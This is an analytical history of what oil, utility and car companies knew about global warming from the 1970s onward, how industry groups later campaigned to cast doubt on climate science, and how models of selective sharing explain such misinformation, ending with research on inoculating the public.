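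EPRI also paid for two studies, which it openly summarised in its magazine in 1978. John Laurmann of Stanford University thought the evidence suggested starting a 50-year move away from carbon fuels immediately, although climate change might prove negligible or worse than expected. The consulting firm Radian calculated that utilities would become the largest American source of emissions by 2000, and concluded that the United States could not solve the problem alone. *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial*, a study of 188 utility-industry documents, found that the industry's messages before 1980 broadly matched the science. But utilities were also investing heavily in new coal plants. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that what executives said in private remains largely unknown.

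### General Motors

General Motors did some of its own modelling. Ruth Reck, a physical chemist who joined its laboratories in 1965, told Joselow that executives had hoped fine particles from exhausts and smokestacks would cool the air enough to cancel the warming from carbon dioxide. She found that the particles stay in the air too briefly to do that, while carbon dioxide persists. Manabe and Wetherald lent her their climate model, on which James Black later based his estimates for Exxon, and she ran it on General Motors' computers. With the company's permission, she published in *Science* in 1975.

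Reck recalled briefing the company's chief lobbyist and two men who became chairman, Roger Smith in 1981 and Robert Stempel in 1990. Joselow's account of the briefings relies on decades-old memories, and Stempel's seems to have taken place around 1990, when global warming was already in the newspapers. So there is good evidence of what the company's scientists knew in the 1970s, but weaker evidence of what its executives were told. Robert Frosch, who ran the laboratories in the 1980s, remembered asking how the company would cope with whatever regulations followed.

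### Total and Elf

The clearest early warning to French companies appeared in 1971 in Total's magazine, *Total Information*. In a special issue on the environment, with a foreword by the chief executive, the geographer François Durand-Dastès wrote that he expected carbon dioxide to reach 400 ppm around 2010 if fuel use kept growing at the same rate. He thought this might warm the air by 1 to 1.5 °C, change the winds and melt at least some of the polar ice. Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, who found the article, interviewed him for *Early warnings and emerging accountability* (2021), and he told them that such estimates were more or less common in the journals he read.

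The magazine had a print run of about 6,000, and anyone could read it in the French national library, so the article was not a secret. Bonneuil and colleagues searched the magazines of Total and Elf, a French oil company that Total absorbed in 1999, and found no mention of climate change from 1972 to 1988. It is still unknown whether staff discussed it internally in those years.

Bernard Tramier, Elf's environmental director, recalled realizing how serious global warming was at an industry meeting in Houston in 1984. Exxon's representatives, who had been discreet about their research, shared their concerns there with the other big oil companies. Early in 1986 Tramier wrote to Elf's executive committee that all models predicted global warming, though its size was uncertain. He added that people were already talking of taxing fossil fuels and that the industry would have to "prepare to defend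 itself". The minutes of the committee's March meeting cover the subject.

### Shell's confidential study

Shell had commissioned studies of the greenhouse effect since 1981, according to Climate Files. A working group of its staff finished a review in April 1986, and the company issued it internally two years later, marked confidential, as *The Greenhouse Effect* (Shell, 1988). The group expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double by the third quarter of the 21st century, which would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.3 °C, with other gases adding to the warming. It said the resulting changes could be larger than any in the past 12,000 years.

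The summary attributed that range to the most sophisticated models. In the body of the study, however, the 1.3 to 3.3 °C range comes from simpler models. The sophisticated ones, which simulate winds as well as temperature, give 1.3 to 3.9 °C. A director who read only the summary would therefore have seen an upper end 0.6 °C too low.

Shell's planners made their own forecast of emissions, based on scenarios of energy use to 2005 and rough sketches of 2050. They put emissions in 2050 at 10 to 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon, and noted that this was at the very bottom of the range of other institutions' estimates, partly because they expected economies to keep using less energy for each unit of output. Shell also calculated its own share of the world's carbon emissions, which Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show* gives as 4% in 1984. The article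 adds that a Shell spokesman would not confirm or deny that the documents were genuine.

The working group saw no need for immediate remedial action. But it warned that warming would probably not stand out from natural variation before the end of the century, and that by then it "could be too late to take effective countermeasures". It advised Shell to study policy and energy options instead of trying to predict the effects exactly, and wanted the energy industry to help governments find a solution.

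### How the numbers turned out

Some of these forecasts were specific enough to check. The table includes one that Chauncey Starr published in *Scientific American* in 1971, shortly before he became EPRI's first president.

| Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's science advisers, 1965 | 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 | About 16% more |
| Starr, 1971 | 375 to 400 ppm by 2000 | 370 ppm |
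| Total's magazine, 1971 | 400 ppm around 2010 | 400 ppm in 2015 |
| Radian for EPRI, 1978 | Utilities emit 30 to 40% of US carbon dioxide by 2000 | About 40% |
| Shell's planners, 1986 | 10 to 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2050 | About 10 billion already |

The forecasts of CO2 concentration were all somewhat high, but accurate enough for planning. Temperature was harder to forecast. Starr thought the Earth might warm by 1 °C by 2000, which was more than it did, and most of the other warnings gave no dates for particular temperatures. Shell combined its own fuel estimates with other people's climate models, much as Exxon's planners did in 1982. No other company is known to have produced a series of temperature forecasts from its own models, as Exxon did.

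### Was it only public science?

Defenders of the industry reply that none of this was secret and that governments knew too, which is largely true of the 1950s and 1960s. *The New York Times* covered Plass's research in 1953 under the headline "How Industry May Change Climate", as the Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024) recounts. Johnson told Congress about the rise in carbon dioxide in 1965. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, called it clearly a problem in a 1969 memo, which PBS has published with commentary. Ikard was passing on a government report that was three days old. These documents don't support the charge that the oil industry discovered global warming and hid it.

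These documents do show who received the information. A speech by the API's president or the minutes of Elf's executive committee show that the warning reached particular decision-makers, whereas a scientific paper in a library doesn't show that any executive read it. Franta concludes from the 1954 proposal and Teller's talk that industry leaders knew before 1960 of a potentially dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. The talk supports that for those who attended, but the proposal, a grant application about tree rings, may have gone no further than the API's research staff. The Center for Climate Integrity, which backs lawsuits against oil companies, funded Franta's work, but anyone can check the documents he reproduces.

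The internal papers also show what the companies expected global warming to mean for their business. Tramier connected warming with taxes on fuel, and Shell's group calculated how much of the carbon came from Shell's products. Newspaper readers in 1986 could not have learned of these expectations. Franta (2018), in Project Syndicate, criticizes Shell and Exxon for refusing to warn the public of the damage their own researchers predicted. That criticism is fair for the 1980s, but in 1991 Shell released a film, *Climate of Concern*, which repeated much of the confidential study's warning and described action now as "the only safe insurance", as ThinkProgress' *Confidential Shell document shows oil giant knew about climate impacts* notes.

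The documents are most useful as a baseline for later statements. In private and often in public, these companies and their trade associations had treated the greenhouse effect as real and its size as uncertain. Franta found in a later paper that the API was already playing down the danger in a 1980 booklet, but even that booklet accepted that fossil fuels could cause warming.

The comparison between companies is less secure, because it depends on whose files historians have seen. Total lets researchers into part of its archive, and Bonneuil and colleagues note that other oil majors might yield as much detail if they did the same. Similarly, the lack of any known record that Ford's executives were told about climate change could mean that nobody told them or that the record hasn't been found.

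## The campaign to cast doubt on climate science

In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and later that year the United Nations set up the IPCC. Limits on emissions now looked possible, and several industries that had largely accepted the science began paying for publicity that disputed it.

### The tobacco model

Cigarette makers had started doing the same in December 1953. Soon after researchers reported that painting mice with cigarette tar gave them tumours, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. John Hill, who ran the firm, advised them to call for more research, fund some themselves, and keep supplying the press with scientists who had doubts, rather than attack the existing research directly. In January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement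 to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to fund research on the question.

A promise of research sounds responsible, and a company can keep asking for more research indefinitely because science is never finished. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described this method in a memo. "Doubt is our product," the executive wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already absorbed. The companies only had to convince people that scientists still disagreed, not that smoking was safe.

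*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history of the largest industry coalition on climate, traces this practice to the lead industry in 1918, so tobacco companies didn't invent it. But some people and organisations that had worked for tobacco companies later took part in the climate campaign.

### Exxon's memo and the coal advertisements

In August 1988 Joseph Carlson, an Exxon spokesman, drafted a company position on the greenhouse effect. He proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the scientists' conclusions and resist exaggeration that might push the world into uneconomic alternatives to fossil fuels. This advice was defensible at the time, because the IPCC had not yet reported and Exxon's own scientists were unsure how much warming to expect. It became harder to defend as the uncertainty shrank and the company kept repeating the message. Exxon staff added a second theme,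 "costs/political realities", in a 1989 strategy memo that Supran quoted to the Senate Budget Committee.

Coal and power companies were blunter. In 1991 their trade associations, including the Edison Electric Institute, set up and funded the Information Council on the Environment, a front group that argued the industry's case while presenting itself as independent. Its planners wrote that they wanted to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". They tested newspaper and radio advertisements in a few small cities, including Fargo, North Dakota, and Bowling Green, Kentucky, aiming mainly at older men with little education and younger women on low incomes. In one advertisement they asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer. Their scientific advisers knew that one city's temperature is very poor evidence about the global average. The council collapsed within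 months, after somebody leaked its plans to the press.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition lasted much longer. The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, started it in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, and two years later it had 79. Brulle found that electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the membership on average, and oil and gas about 15%. The API represented all the big oil companies in the coalition from the beginning. The coalition became a separate body in October 1991 because only recognised non-profit organisations could attend the coming United Nations conference on the environment in Rio de Janeiro.

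The coalition disputed the science, paid for economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied. The day before the IPCC presented its 1992 assessment, the coalition held a press conference at which two well-known critics of climate science, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, argued that there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. In Rio it handed out a video about how extra carbon dioxide would help crops grow and feed the hungry. It hired the firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had led the pesticide industry's attack on Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in the 1960s, to run its publicity. Before the 1995 climate talks in Berlin, it circulated a report by the forecasting company AccuWeather that severe weather had not increased. A report by the US National Climatic Data Center contradicted this.

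The best evidence that the coalition knew better is a primer on climate science that its advisers drafted in 1995. L. S. Bernstein of Mobil, the lead author, wrote that the contrarians' theories did not "offer convincing arguments" against the conventional explanation of greenhouse warming. The coalition's operating committee asked for the section on contrarians to be removed. Bernstein also wrote that the potential for a human effect on the climate was undeniable, but that nobody could yet predict how large it would be. Brulle therefore goes slightly too far in describing the primer as accepting human-driven climate change as established fact. The coalition could honestly have called the size of the warming uncertain, but not promoted Michaels and Singer as though their case were strong.

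That December the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence" pointed to a human influence on the climate. Critics linked to the coalition accused Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter behind this finding, of cutting references to uncertainty for political reasons. One of them, the physicist Frederick Seitz, made the charge in *The Wall Street Journal*. He had earlier overseen medical research grants for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, defended Santer, and governments endorsed the report the following July. An IPCC official later told Brulle that the attack had been "totally ineffective".

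That verdict concerned the negotiators, who had their own scientific advisers. The coalition did better with the American public and Congress. In September 1997, before the Kyoto climate conference, the coalition and several trade associations launched the Global Climate Information Project, which ran a $13 million advertising campaign arguing that the treaty would raise petrol prices and exempt poorer countries. In November a former lobbyist sent the coalition a memo about what Climate Files calls an astroturf campaign against the treaty, meaning paid campaigning made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

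The coalition disbanded in January 2002, after President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. In talking points for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, officials wrote that Bush had rejected the treaty "in part, based on input from you". This is weak evidence of influence, because officials meeting a friendly lobby tend to flatter it, and the Senate had been hostile to the treaty for years.

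### The American Petroleum Institute's plan of 1998

In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto conference, someone leaked the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, a draft by a team that the American Petroleum Institute had convened. According to Climate Files, the team included representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the electric utility Southern Company, and conservative and libertarian organisations. The plan's stated goal was for most Americans to recognise significant uncertainties in climate science, and so to raise questions among policymakers, such as members of Congress. The team proposed to measure public opinion before the campaign and at intervals during it.

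The team also decided that it would have won when ordinary citizens "understand" the uncertainties and those uncertainties had become part of the conventional wisdom. The Center for International Environmental Law's *Smoke and Fumes* (2017) reproduces another condition, that people promoting the Kyoto treaty on the basis of existing science should "appear to be out of touch with reality". None of these conditions depended on what scientists discovered. If new research had removed most of the uncertainty in 1999, the team would have been further from victory by its own definition, and would have had more reason to campaign.

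The team wanted to set up a Global Climate Science Data Center in Washington, a non-profit educational foundation whose first staff would be on loan from companies with "a major interest in the climate issue". Steve Milloy represented the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition on the team. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* lists the coalition among the organisations involved. The cigarette maker Philip Morris had created the coalition in 1993 to fight rules on second-hand smoke.

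The plan is better evidence of what these people wanted than of what they did, because it was a draft and there is no sign that the data centre ever opened. Brulle found that the Global Climate Coalition and its partners also tried to raise money for a campaign that year. But most member companies thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway, and an official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there".

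### Think tanks, scientists and money

ExxonMobil paid organisations that disputed climate science. In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained in a letter to the company that it had given $2.9 million the year before to 39 American groups that misrepresented the evidence. The grants equalled roughly one dollar in every 12,000 of ExxonMobil's 2005 profit, which was about $36 billion. The company announced in 2008 that it would stop funding several such groups, but it supported the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, until 2018. ExxonMobil, the API and a Koch family foundation also paid for a 2007 article that called it "highly premature" to predict the extinction of polar bears across the Arctic within the century.

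The cost of the whole campaign is much harder to establish. The tax records Brulle used show that the Global Climate Coalition spent $8.3 million in total, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. Companies paid dues of between $2,500 and $10,000 in 1994. But the records begin only in 1994 and do not show what the money bought. The 1997 advertising campaign alone cost $13 million, more than the coalition's total recorded spending, so its accounts clearly understate what its members spent.

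In an earlier study, *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), Brulle added up the income of 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change, including think tanks and trade associations. They took in just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That figure is an upper limit on the money for their climate work, because large think tanks also work on issues such as taxes, health and defence, and Brulle could not separate the two. Some newspapers wrongly reported it as the annual budget of climate denial. He could trace only about $64 million a year, or 7%, to particular charitable foundations, and a growing share came through funds that conceal the donor. The identifiable grants came overwhelmingly from conservative foundations, many of which oppose regulation of any kind. He did not find that oil companies supplied most of the money.

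### Paid columns and chief executives

Mobil bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* every Thursday from 1972, and ExxonMobil continued until 2001. The columns looked like editorials, and the company paid about $31,000 for each in 2016 dollars. In one from 1997, Mobil said that "the science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that might plunge economies into turmoil, and that nobody knew what role man-made gases might play.

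ExxonMobil did the same after the merger. In 2000 it ran a column headed "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past sea temperatures reconstructed by the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. Keigwin called the company's use of his data "very misleading", because the data came from only one region of the Atlantic, the Sargasso Sea, and had no bearing on whether people were warming the planet.

Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive until the end of 2005, wrote in 2000 that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. Exxon's own planners had expected the warming to become noticeable around that time. In 2001 Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, co-authored the IPCC summary that attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities. Raymond was still pointing to sunspots and the wobble of the Earth in a 2005 television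 interview.

His successor, Rex Tillerson, conceded more. He told Congress in 2010 that greenhouse gases from industry contributed to climate change, but added that no available model was "competent". In 2013 he still spoke of uncertainty about the "principal drivers" of climate change. By then, the models his company's scientists had built were up to 30 years old, and he could have had their predictions checked against measured temperatures.

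### Comparing what the company wrote in private and in public

When journalists published Exxon's internal papers in 2015, the company accused them of cherry-picking and invited the public to read the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, recording whether each of 187 documents acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and human-caused. Many took no position. One author classified all the documents, and both separately classified a sample of 36, agreeing on the overall verdict 89% of the time.

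They had to decide which doubts were unreasonable, since honest scientists have doubts too. They excused any doubt that warming was real up to 1990, and doubt that people were causing it up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC reached those conclusions. The percentages below are shares of the documents that took a position.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed only unreasonable doubt |
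|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Paid columns in *The New York Times* | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The rule matters a great deal for the internal papers, nearly all of which date from before 1990. Without it, only 17% of them simply acknowledge human-caused warming, 61% mix acknowledgement with doubt, and 22% express only doubt. So the 80% does not show that Exxon's staff were sure. They usually wrote that carbon dioxide would probably warm the Earth and that much remained uncertain. Supran and Oreskes fairly describe the columns as reflecting only the doubtful half of that discussion. The columns also had a far larger audience. The newspaper had millions of readers, while other authors had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper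 21 times.

Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. They also found that the company had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it, contrary to what its critics sometimes claim. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has campaigned against ExxonMobil, paid for part of the work.

### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, objected in the same journal that Supran and Oreskes had examined fewer than 3% of the company's columns in the newspaper and had obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until the end of 1999. He also cited a negative review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of document analysis.

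The first objection is weak, because most of the columns had nothing to do with climate. The researchers answered it anyway in 2020 with a search that found 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. They say this strengthens their result, although the share is lower than the original 81%.

The second objection is serious because almost all the climate columns before the merger were Mobil's, while the internal papers and scientific articles were mostly Exxon's. If Exxon's internal papers accepted that the Earth was warming and Mobil's columns called it uncertain, that doesn't by itself show that either company contradicted itself.

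Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, argue that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. That may hold in law, but it doesn't show that anyone was insincere. Their other evidence is stronger. After the merger, 12 of the 16 columns that took a position from 2000 to 2004 expressed doubt, while the same company's scientists were publishing papers that took human-caused warming for granted. They also found a 1983 Mobil status report that put the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.7 to 3.3 °C and mentioned possible restrictions on fossil fuels. A Mobil employee also dismissed the contrarians in the coalition's 1995 primer, two years before Mobil's column claiming that the human role was unknown.

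So the charge holds against both Mobil and ExxonMobil when each company's papers are considered separately, though with fewer documents for each than the combined table suggests. The case against Exxon before the merger rests more on its other publications than on the columns. In a 1996 publication, Exxon called the idea that fossil fuels affect the climate an "unproven theory".

Swarup didn't disclose that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf for her review, which the company commissioned for its defence against lawsuits. Supran and Oreskes treat this as another example of the strategy they had described. Their complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about the two companies.

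### The companies that left

BP quit the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, by Brulle's account, as the coalition's position on the science grew less credible. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford University that the time to consider policy was when a link between greenhouse gases and climate change could not be discounted, without waiting for conclusive proof. A photograph in Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* shows protesters in devil costumes at Shell's annual meeting that month, objecting to its membership of the coalition. Shell left in 1998. Most of the other big oil and car companies followed, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners, and in 2000 the coalition restricted its membership to trade associations.

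BP and Shell had seen the same science as Exxon and sold the same products, yet they left the Global Climate Coalition, so the industry's interests did not force every company to deny the problem. But they gave up little by leaving, because both stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which kept arguing against limits on emissions, partly with their dues.

### From denial to delay

ExxonMobil's columns changed after 2004. Supran and Oreskes found 15 from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, for example by discussing energy efficiency. Thirteen used the word "risk". The company did not plainly state in any of the 15 that climate change was real and human-caused, or that it had changed its mind.

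*Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget committees, covers more recent years. It followed a nearly three-year inquiry into ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP, the API and the US Chamber of Commerce. The subpoenas reached back only to 30 November 2015, so the staff learned little new about the 1980s and 1990s. They accuse the six organizations of redacting or withholding more than 4,000 documents, and the Chamber of handing over only 24.

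House Oversight Committee Democrats' *New Joint Bicameral Staff Report Reveals Big Oil's Campaign of Climate Denial* (2024) is most quoted for its finding that the companies do not dispute, internally, having known since the 1960s that fossil fuels cause climate change. Its example is a December 2015 email in which an Exxon communications adviser wrote that the company didn't really "dispute much of what these stories report", referring to that year's newspaper investigations. The email is embarrassing because an early draft of Exxon's response had accused the reporters of "journalistic malpractice". But one adviser's remark about Exxon cannot establish what a whole industry accepts about the 1960s.

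The documents on recent messages are stronger evidence. ExxonMobil advertised its research on fuel from algae while estimating in internal talking points that developing and deploying it would cost billions of dollars, and it later cancelled the programme. In 2019 a BP executive wrote that a federal official's legal argument for ending direct regulation of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, was "aligned with our thinking". When the government rolled back the rules the next year, BP said publicly that it disagreed. Sheldon Whitehouse, who chaired the Senate committee, described the industry's change in messaging as a move "from denial to duplicity", as quoted in DeSmog's *Congressional Investigation Reveals New Evidence of Big Oil’s Decades-Long Campaign* (2024).

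The companies were already using cost as an argument for delay before it stopped being credible to deny the warming. In July 1989, a month after it was founded, the Global Climate Coalition released a study it had commissioned, which estimated that cutting emissions by 20% would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. In 1998 it circulated another study, which put the cost of the Kyoto treaty at $2,700 for a family of four. Exxon used the same figure that year and credited it to "independent economists". Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, has since said that they deliberately left out most of the cost of failing to act.

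The newer messages are also harder to call false. In 2016 the API drafted a print advertisement showing people skydiving and playing basketball, with a caption thanking natural gas for the cleanest air in 25 years. Burning gas gives off much less soot and sulphur than burning coal, so the claim may well be accurate. But the caption leaves out the carbon dioxide from burning gas and the methane that leaks beforehand.

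## How true studies can be used to mislead

ExxonMobil's graph of Sargasso Sea temperatures came from real measurements, and the API's line about the cleanest air in 25 years may well have been true. Both could mislead because of what they left out. Tobacco companies had used this method much earlier. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a pamphlet that the industry's research committee sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers in 1954, which emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. Publicising only the genuine studies that favour one side is called selective sharing. It requires no false data, because research on any difficult question produces some misleading results, and a campaign only has to collect them.

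### Thirty honest studies

Suppose a product is harmful, but scientists can test it only with noisy trials. Each trial shows damage with probability 0.6 if the product is harmful and 0.4 if it is not. Thirty teams run ten trials each and report their results honestly. On average, 19 teams see damage in six or more trials, six see it in exactly five, and five see it in four or fewer. The reports from those last five teams are honest, but they are evidence that the product is safe.

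A trial that shows damage is 1.5 times as likely if the product is harmful (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and a trial that shows none is 1.5 times as likely if it is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, therefore gives:

new odds of harm = old odds × 1.5^(D − N)

Here D is the number of trials that showed damage and N the number that did not. An observer who starts at even odds reads only the five misleading studies, each with four trials that showed damage and six that didn't. D − N is −2 for each study and −10 in total, which moves her odds to about 58 to 1 against harm, or a 1.7% chance that the product is harmful. Her only mistake is to assume that the five studies are typical.

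An average study from the whole group shows damage six times in ten, so its D − N is +2 and it cancels one misleading study. The table shows the observer's belief when she reads some average studies along with the misleading ones.

| What the observer reads | Total D − N | Belief that the product is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The five misleading studies | −10 | 1.7% |
| Those five and three average studies | −4 | 16% |
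| Those five and five average studies | 0 | 50% |
| Those five and ten average studies | +10 | 98% |
| All 30 studies, once each | +60 | Odds of about 37 billion to 1 |

Larger studies would give the campaign far fewer misleading results to share. With 100 trials in each, only about 2% of studies point the wrong way, and there is a 60% chance that none of 30 such studies would. Without any extra money, the scientists could have run their 300 trials as three studies of 100, with a 95% chance that none would mislead.

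More scientists may not help. If 60 teams run ten trials each, the campaign has about ten misleading studies to pass on. An observer who reads those and five average studies is back to 1.7% confidence in the truth, compared with 50% if there were 30 teams.

### A simulation with a propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, built a simulation on the same arithmetic, in which scientists compare a familiar action that works half the time with an uncertain one that is slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the uncertain action is better. Those who favour it test it in every round, while the others stay with the familiar action and learn nothing new from it. All of them then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

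In the simulations, policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the uncertain action, which is in fact the better one, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by the same rule the scientists use. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the better action look worse. In many of the simulations, the policymakers were close to certain that the better action was worse by the time every scientist was more than 99% sure that it was better. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

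Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when each study was larger, and when the difference between the two actions was greater. Adding scientists to the field often made policymakers do worse if each still listened to the same number of them, as in the example with 60 teams. Policymakers could hear the same study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained.

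Earlier work with this kind of model had found that scientists often reach the right answer more reliably if they take longer to agree, because they are less likely to settle on a wrong one after a run of misleading results. But in this model, when the propagandist has more influence on the policymakers than the scientists do, every extra round of debate moves the policymakers further from the truth. Calling for more research, as John Hill advised the tobacco companies to do in 1953, can therefore help a campaign even if the research is good.

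In a second version, the propagandist has a budget to run honest studies and publishes only the favourable ones. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. The propagandist misled policymakers more with a larger budget, but additional independent scientists now always helped policymakers, because the propagandist could no longer use the scientists' results. The propagandist did best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. In the example above, it takes about 300 trials to obtain five misleading ten-trial studies. Ten single trials that showed no damage, each published as a separate study, would move the observer just as far and take only about 25 trials to find. Readers would dismiss a one-trial study, so the propagandist is limited by how small a study they will accept.

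A campaign usually does better to share favorable studies selectively than to produce its own. Selective sharing costs little because other people pay for the research, and software that can read a whole literature makes finding the right studies even cheaper. There are also no faked results for anyone to expose, and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry science.

Well-meaning journalists can have a similar effect. From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used the rule to demand airtime. In the simulation, a journalist who reported one study from each side never improved policymakers' beliefs and often slowed their progress toward the truth, although they did eventually reach it. With the ten-trial studies above, balanced pairs build up evidence about a quarter as fast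 as pairs chosen at random.

Companies can also influence which honest studies get done. Some makers of heart drugs funded scientists who found that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. Scientists who counted deaths later found that the drugs were killing patients. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar pattern at technology companies. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on nudging users not to share misinformation, and such research draws attention to the users and away from the product.

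The simulation shows that selective sharing can work, but not that it delayed action on smoking. Smoking's popularity and tobacco companies' donations to politicians could also have delayed it. The simulation applies even less well to climate change, because by the 1990s the case for warming rested on physics and a global temperature record, which is more like one very large study than thirty small ones. But a campaign can still pick out small pieces of a large record, such as the temperature of Minneapolis or of one part of the Atlantic.

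### How much doubt an industry will buy

A propagandist in the simulation never asks whether the effort is worth the money. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, put that decision at the centre of an economic model. Their industry pollutes, and scientists hold some probability that the pollution is harmful. The government sets the limit on emissions that citizens would think best given their own beliefs, so the industry gains if citizens worry less than scientists do. It can buy evidence of safety at a fixed price per unit, and citizens treat that evidence as if independent scientists had produced it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

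citizens' odds of harm = scientists' odds of harm ÷ r^m

Here m is the number of units the industry buys, and r is the factor by which one unit shifts the odds. In the worked example, a misleading study with four damage trials has an r of 1.5², or 2.25.

If evidence is cheap enough to be worth buying, the industry does best to spend nothing while scientists think harm unlikely. Once scientists' belief passes a certain level, the industry buys just enough evidence to keep citizens' belief at that level, and spends more as scientists become surer. Past a second, higher level, it stops spending. In one numerical example, the industry bought evidence while scientists' belief was between 30% and 97%, and kept citizens' belief at 30%. With studies that have an r of 2.25, this would take about one study when scientists are at 50%, nearly four at 90% and more than five at 97%.

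The sudden stop occurs because contrary evidence has little effect on people who are almost certain. The industry would have to pay for several studies to change opinion much, and eventually those studies cost more than the lighter regulation is worth. Citizens' belief then jumps from 30% to 97%, although the scientists have learned almost nothing new that year.

Bramoullé and Orset say this is consistent with the long delays between scientific agreement and regulation, and with industries' sudden reversals on tobacco and climate change. The climate campaign only partly fits. The Global Climate Coalition shut down only after President Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, so it may have stopped because it had won. BP had left years earlier, and a model with a single industry lobby can't explain why BP acted differently from the other members. The companies also didn't fall silent, though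 Bramoullé and Orset themselves suspect that direct political lobbying would rise sharply when the publicity stopped.

The two models lead to different conclusions about whether better science protects the public. In the simulation, larger studies leave the propagandist with little material. In the economic model, more precise experiments also make the industry's evidence more persuasive, so the industry campaigns over a wider range of scientific opinion. The results differ because Bramoullé and Orset assume that the industry can always buy a contrary result at the same price, however precise the experiment. That assumption fits an industry that can hire a dissenting scientist or launch an advertising campaign, but the simulation is a better guide to one that has to find real results.

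In the published version, Bramoullé and Orset (2018) add that, under a plausible condition, an industry spreads more doubt when it faces an emissions tax than a direct limit. A likely reason is that a tax also charges firms for the emissions they still make, so they have more to gain from lowering it.

In their model, a government that follows public opinion may prefer to fund little research, or just enough to let the industry reassure people, because reassured citizens feel better off. In an example where scientists start out 90% sure of harm, society obtains about 10% of the best achievable welfare when the government decides on research, and about 53% when an independent funding agency does. The agency does better because it funds far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, which pushes scientists' belief beyond the range where the industry profits from campaigning.

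### Stating the consensus and warning people

In both models, the public would not be misled if it knew what scientists as a whole had found. Researchers have tested in experiments whether telling people this helps. More than 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but most people guess a lower figure.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked 2,167 Americans to estimate the level of agreement before and after reading one or more messages. A pie chart with the 97% figure raised the average estimate by 20 points. The text of the Oregon Petition, in which over 31,000 people with science degrees deny that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming, lowered it by 9. The petition is close to selective sharing, since many of the signatures are genuine but fewer than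 1% of the signatories have a background in climate science. When people saw the chart and then the petition, the two cancelled out.

Other participants read a warning between the chart and the petition. A general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the chart's effect. A longer one, which also pointed out the lack of expertise and the fake signatures, including those of Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls, preserved about two thirds. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine, because people see a weakened form of the argument before the real one.

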